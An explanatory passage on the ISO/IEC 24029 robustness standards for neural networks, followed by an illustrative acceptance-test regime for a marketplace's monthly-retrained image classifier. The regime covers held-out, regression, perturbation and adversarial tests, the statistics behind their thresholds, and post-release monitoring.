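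The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks. The first part, a technical report by ISO/IEC (2021), describes statistical tests, formal proofs and empirical methods such as field trials. It warns that tests are unlikely to vary the inputs enough to guarantee performance. The second part covers formal proofs. In June 2026, ISO/IEC still listed the third part, on statistical methods, as under development, with voting on the draft closed.

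The draft comes closest to requiring evidence about retraining. If a network continues to learn in use, developers would have to test the updated network on both the new and the previous data and keep the results. They would also have to set the thresholds before testing. The draft describes retraining a model on resampled data and measuring how much its performance varies, but only as an example, so a developer could comply without doing this.

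The draft also suggests that a model is robust if its performance varies little between training sets. That describes low training sensitivity reasonably well, but it could mislead a reader who is worried about attacks. Yu and colleagues' undefended networks, for example, had low variance on clean images but failed badly under attack.

### An example of an acceptance test

The thresholds in this illustrative example are invented. A real service would have to base its thresholds on the harm each kind of error could cause.

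An online marketplace uses an image classifier to find prohibited goods in sellers' photographs and retrains it every month. Some sellers may alter their photographs to avoid detection. Before launch, engineers retrain the classifier 20 times with new seeds and resampled data, and run the monthly tests below on each model. If at least 19 models pass, the service can launch. Otherwise, they change the training procedure and start again with new test images.

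One failure in 20 is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 22%, which would mean two or three rejected models a year. The marketplace can accept this only because it tests every model before release.

| Monthly test of the new model | Requirement | Decision if the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 labelled photographs from the past month, kept out of training | At most 100 errors | Keep the current model and check the new training data |
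| 5,000 archived photographs, compared with the current model | At most 150 answers change from right to wrong | Hold the release while reviewers inspect the changed answers |
| 2,000 correctly classified photographs, each with one random change in brightness, compression or noise | At most 12 answers become wrong | Keep the current model and retrain once with a new seed |
| 1,000 photographs of prohibited goods, attacked with full access to the new model at a radius of 4/255 | At least 600 still detected | Keep the current model and investigate the cause |
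| 500 photographs from a newly supported phone | At most 50 errors | Release the model, but send photographs from this phone to human reviewers |

If the new model passes every test, it replaces the current one. If it fails the first test, the engineers also run that test on the current model, which dates from last month and may no longer suit this month's photographs. If both models fail, human reviewers take over until the engineers have a model that passes.

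With 100 errors in 2,000 photographs, the engineers can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 6%. With 12 failures in the third test, they can be equally confident that random changes spoil fewer than 1% of correct answers. In the attack test, 600 detections mean the model would withstand these particular attacks on at least 57% of similar photographs, though a better attack could do more damage. Even a model that passes may miss four in ten attacked photographs, so the marketplace also has people check sellers with previous violations.

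Retraining until a model passes would weaken the tests. If a model slightly below the standard has a 30% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of four such models passes is 76%. The engineers may choose a better seed, but they have to confirm the result on images they didn't use to choose the seed.

After release, reviewers check 300 randomly chosen photographs a week. If they find 25 or more errors, they restore the previous model. At an error rate of 5%, this rule causes a false alarm about once every two years. If the error rate rises to 10%, each weekly check has about an 85% chance of detecting it.

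These checks would probably miss a small attack. If sellers alter 20 of 100,000 photographs, a random sample of 300 has a 6% chance of including one. Reviewers therefore also investigate reports from buyers. When they find an altered photograph that the classifier misclassified, the engineers test the previous model on it. If that model detects the goods, the engineers put it back into use while they repair the new one. If it doesn't, all photographs in the affected category go to human reviewers.
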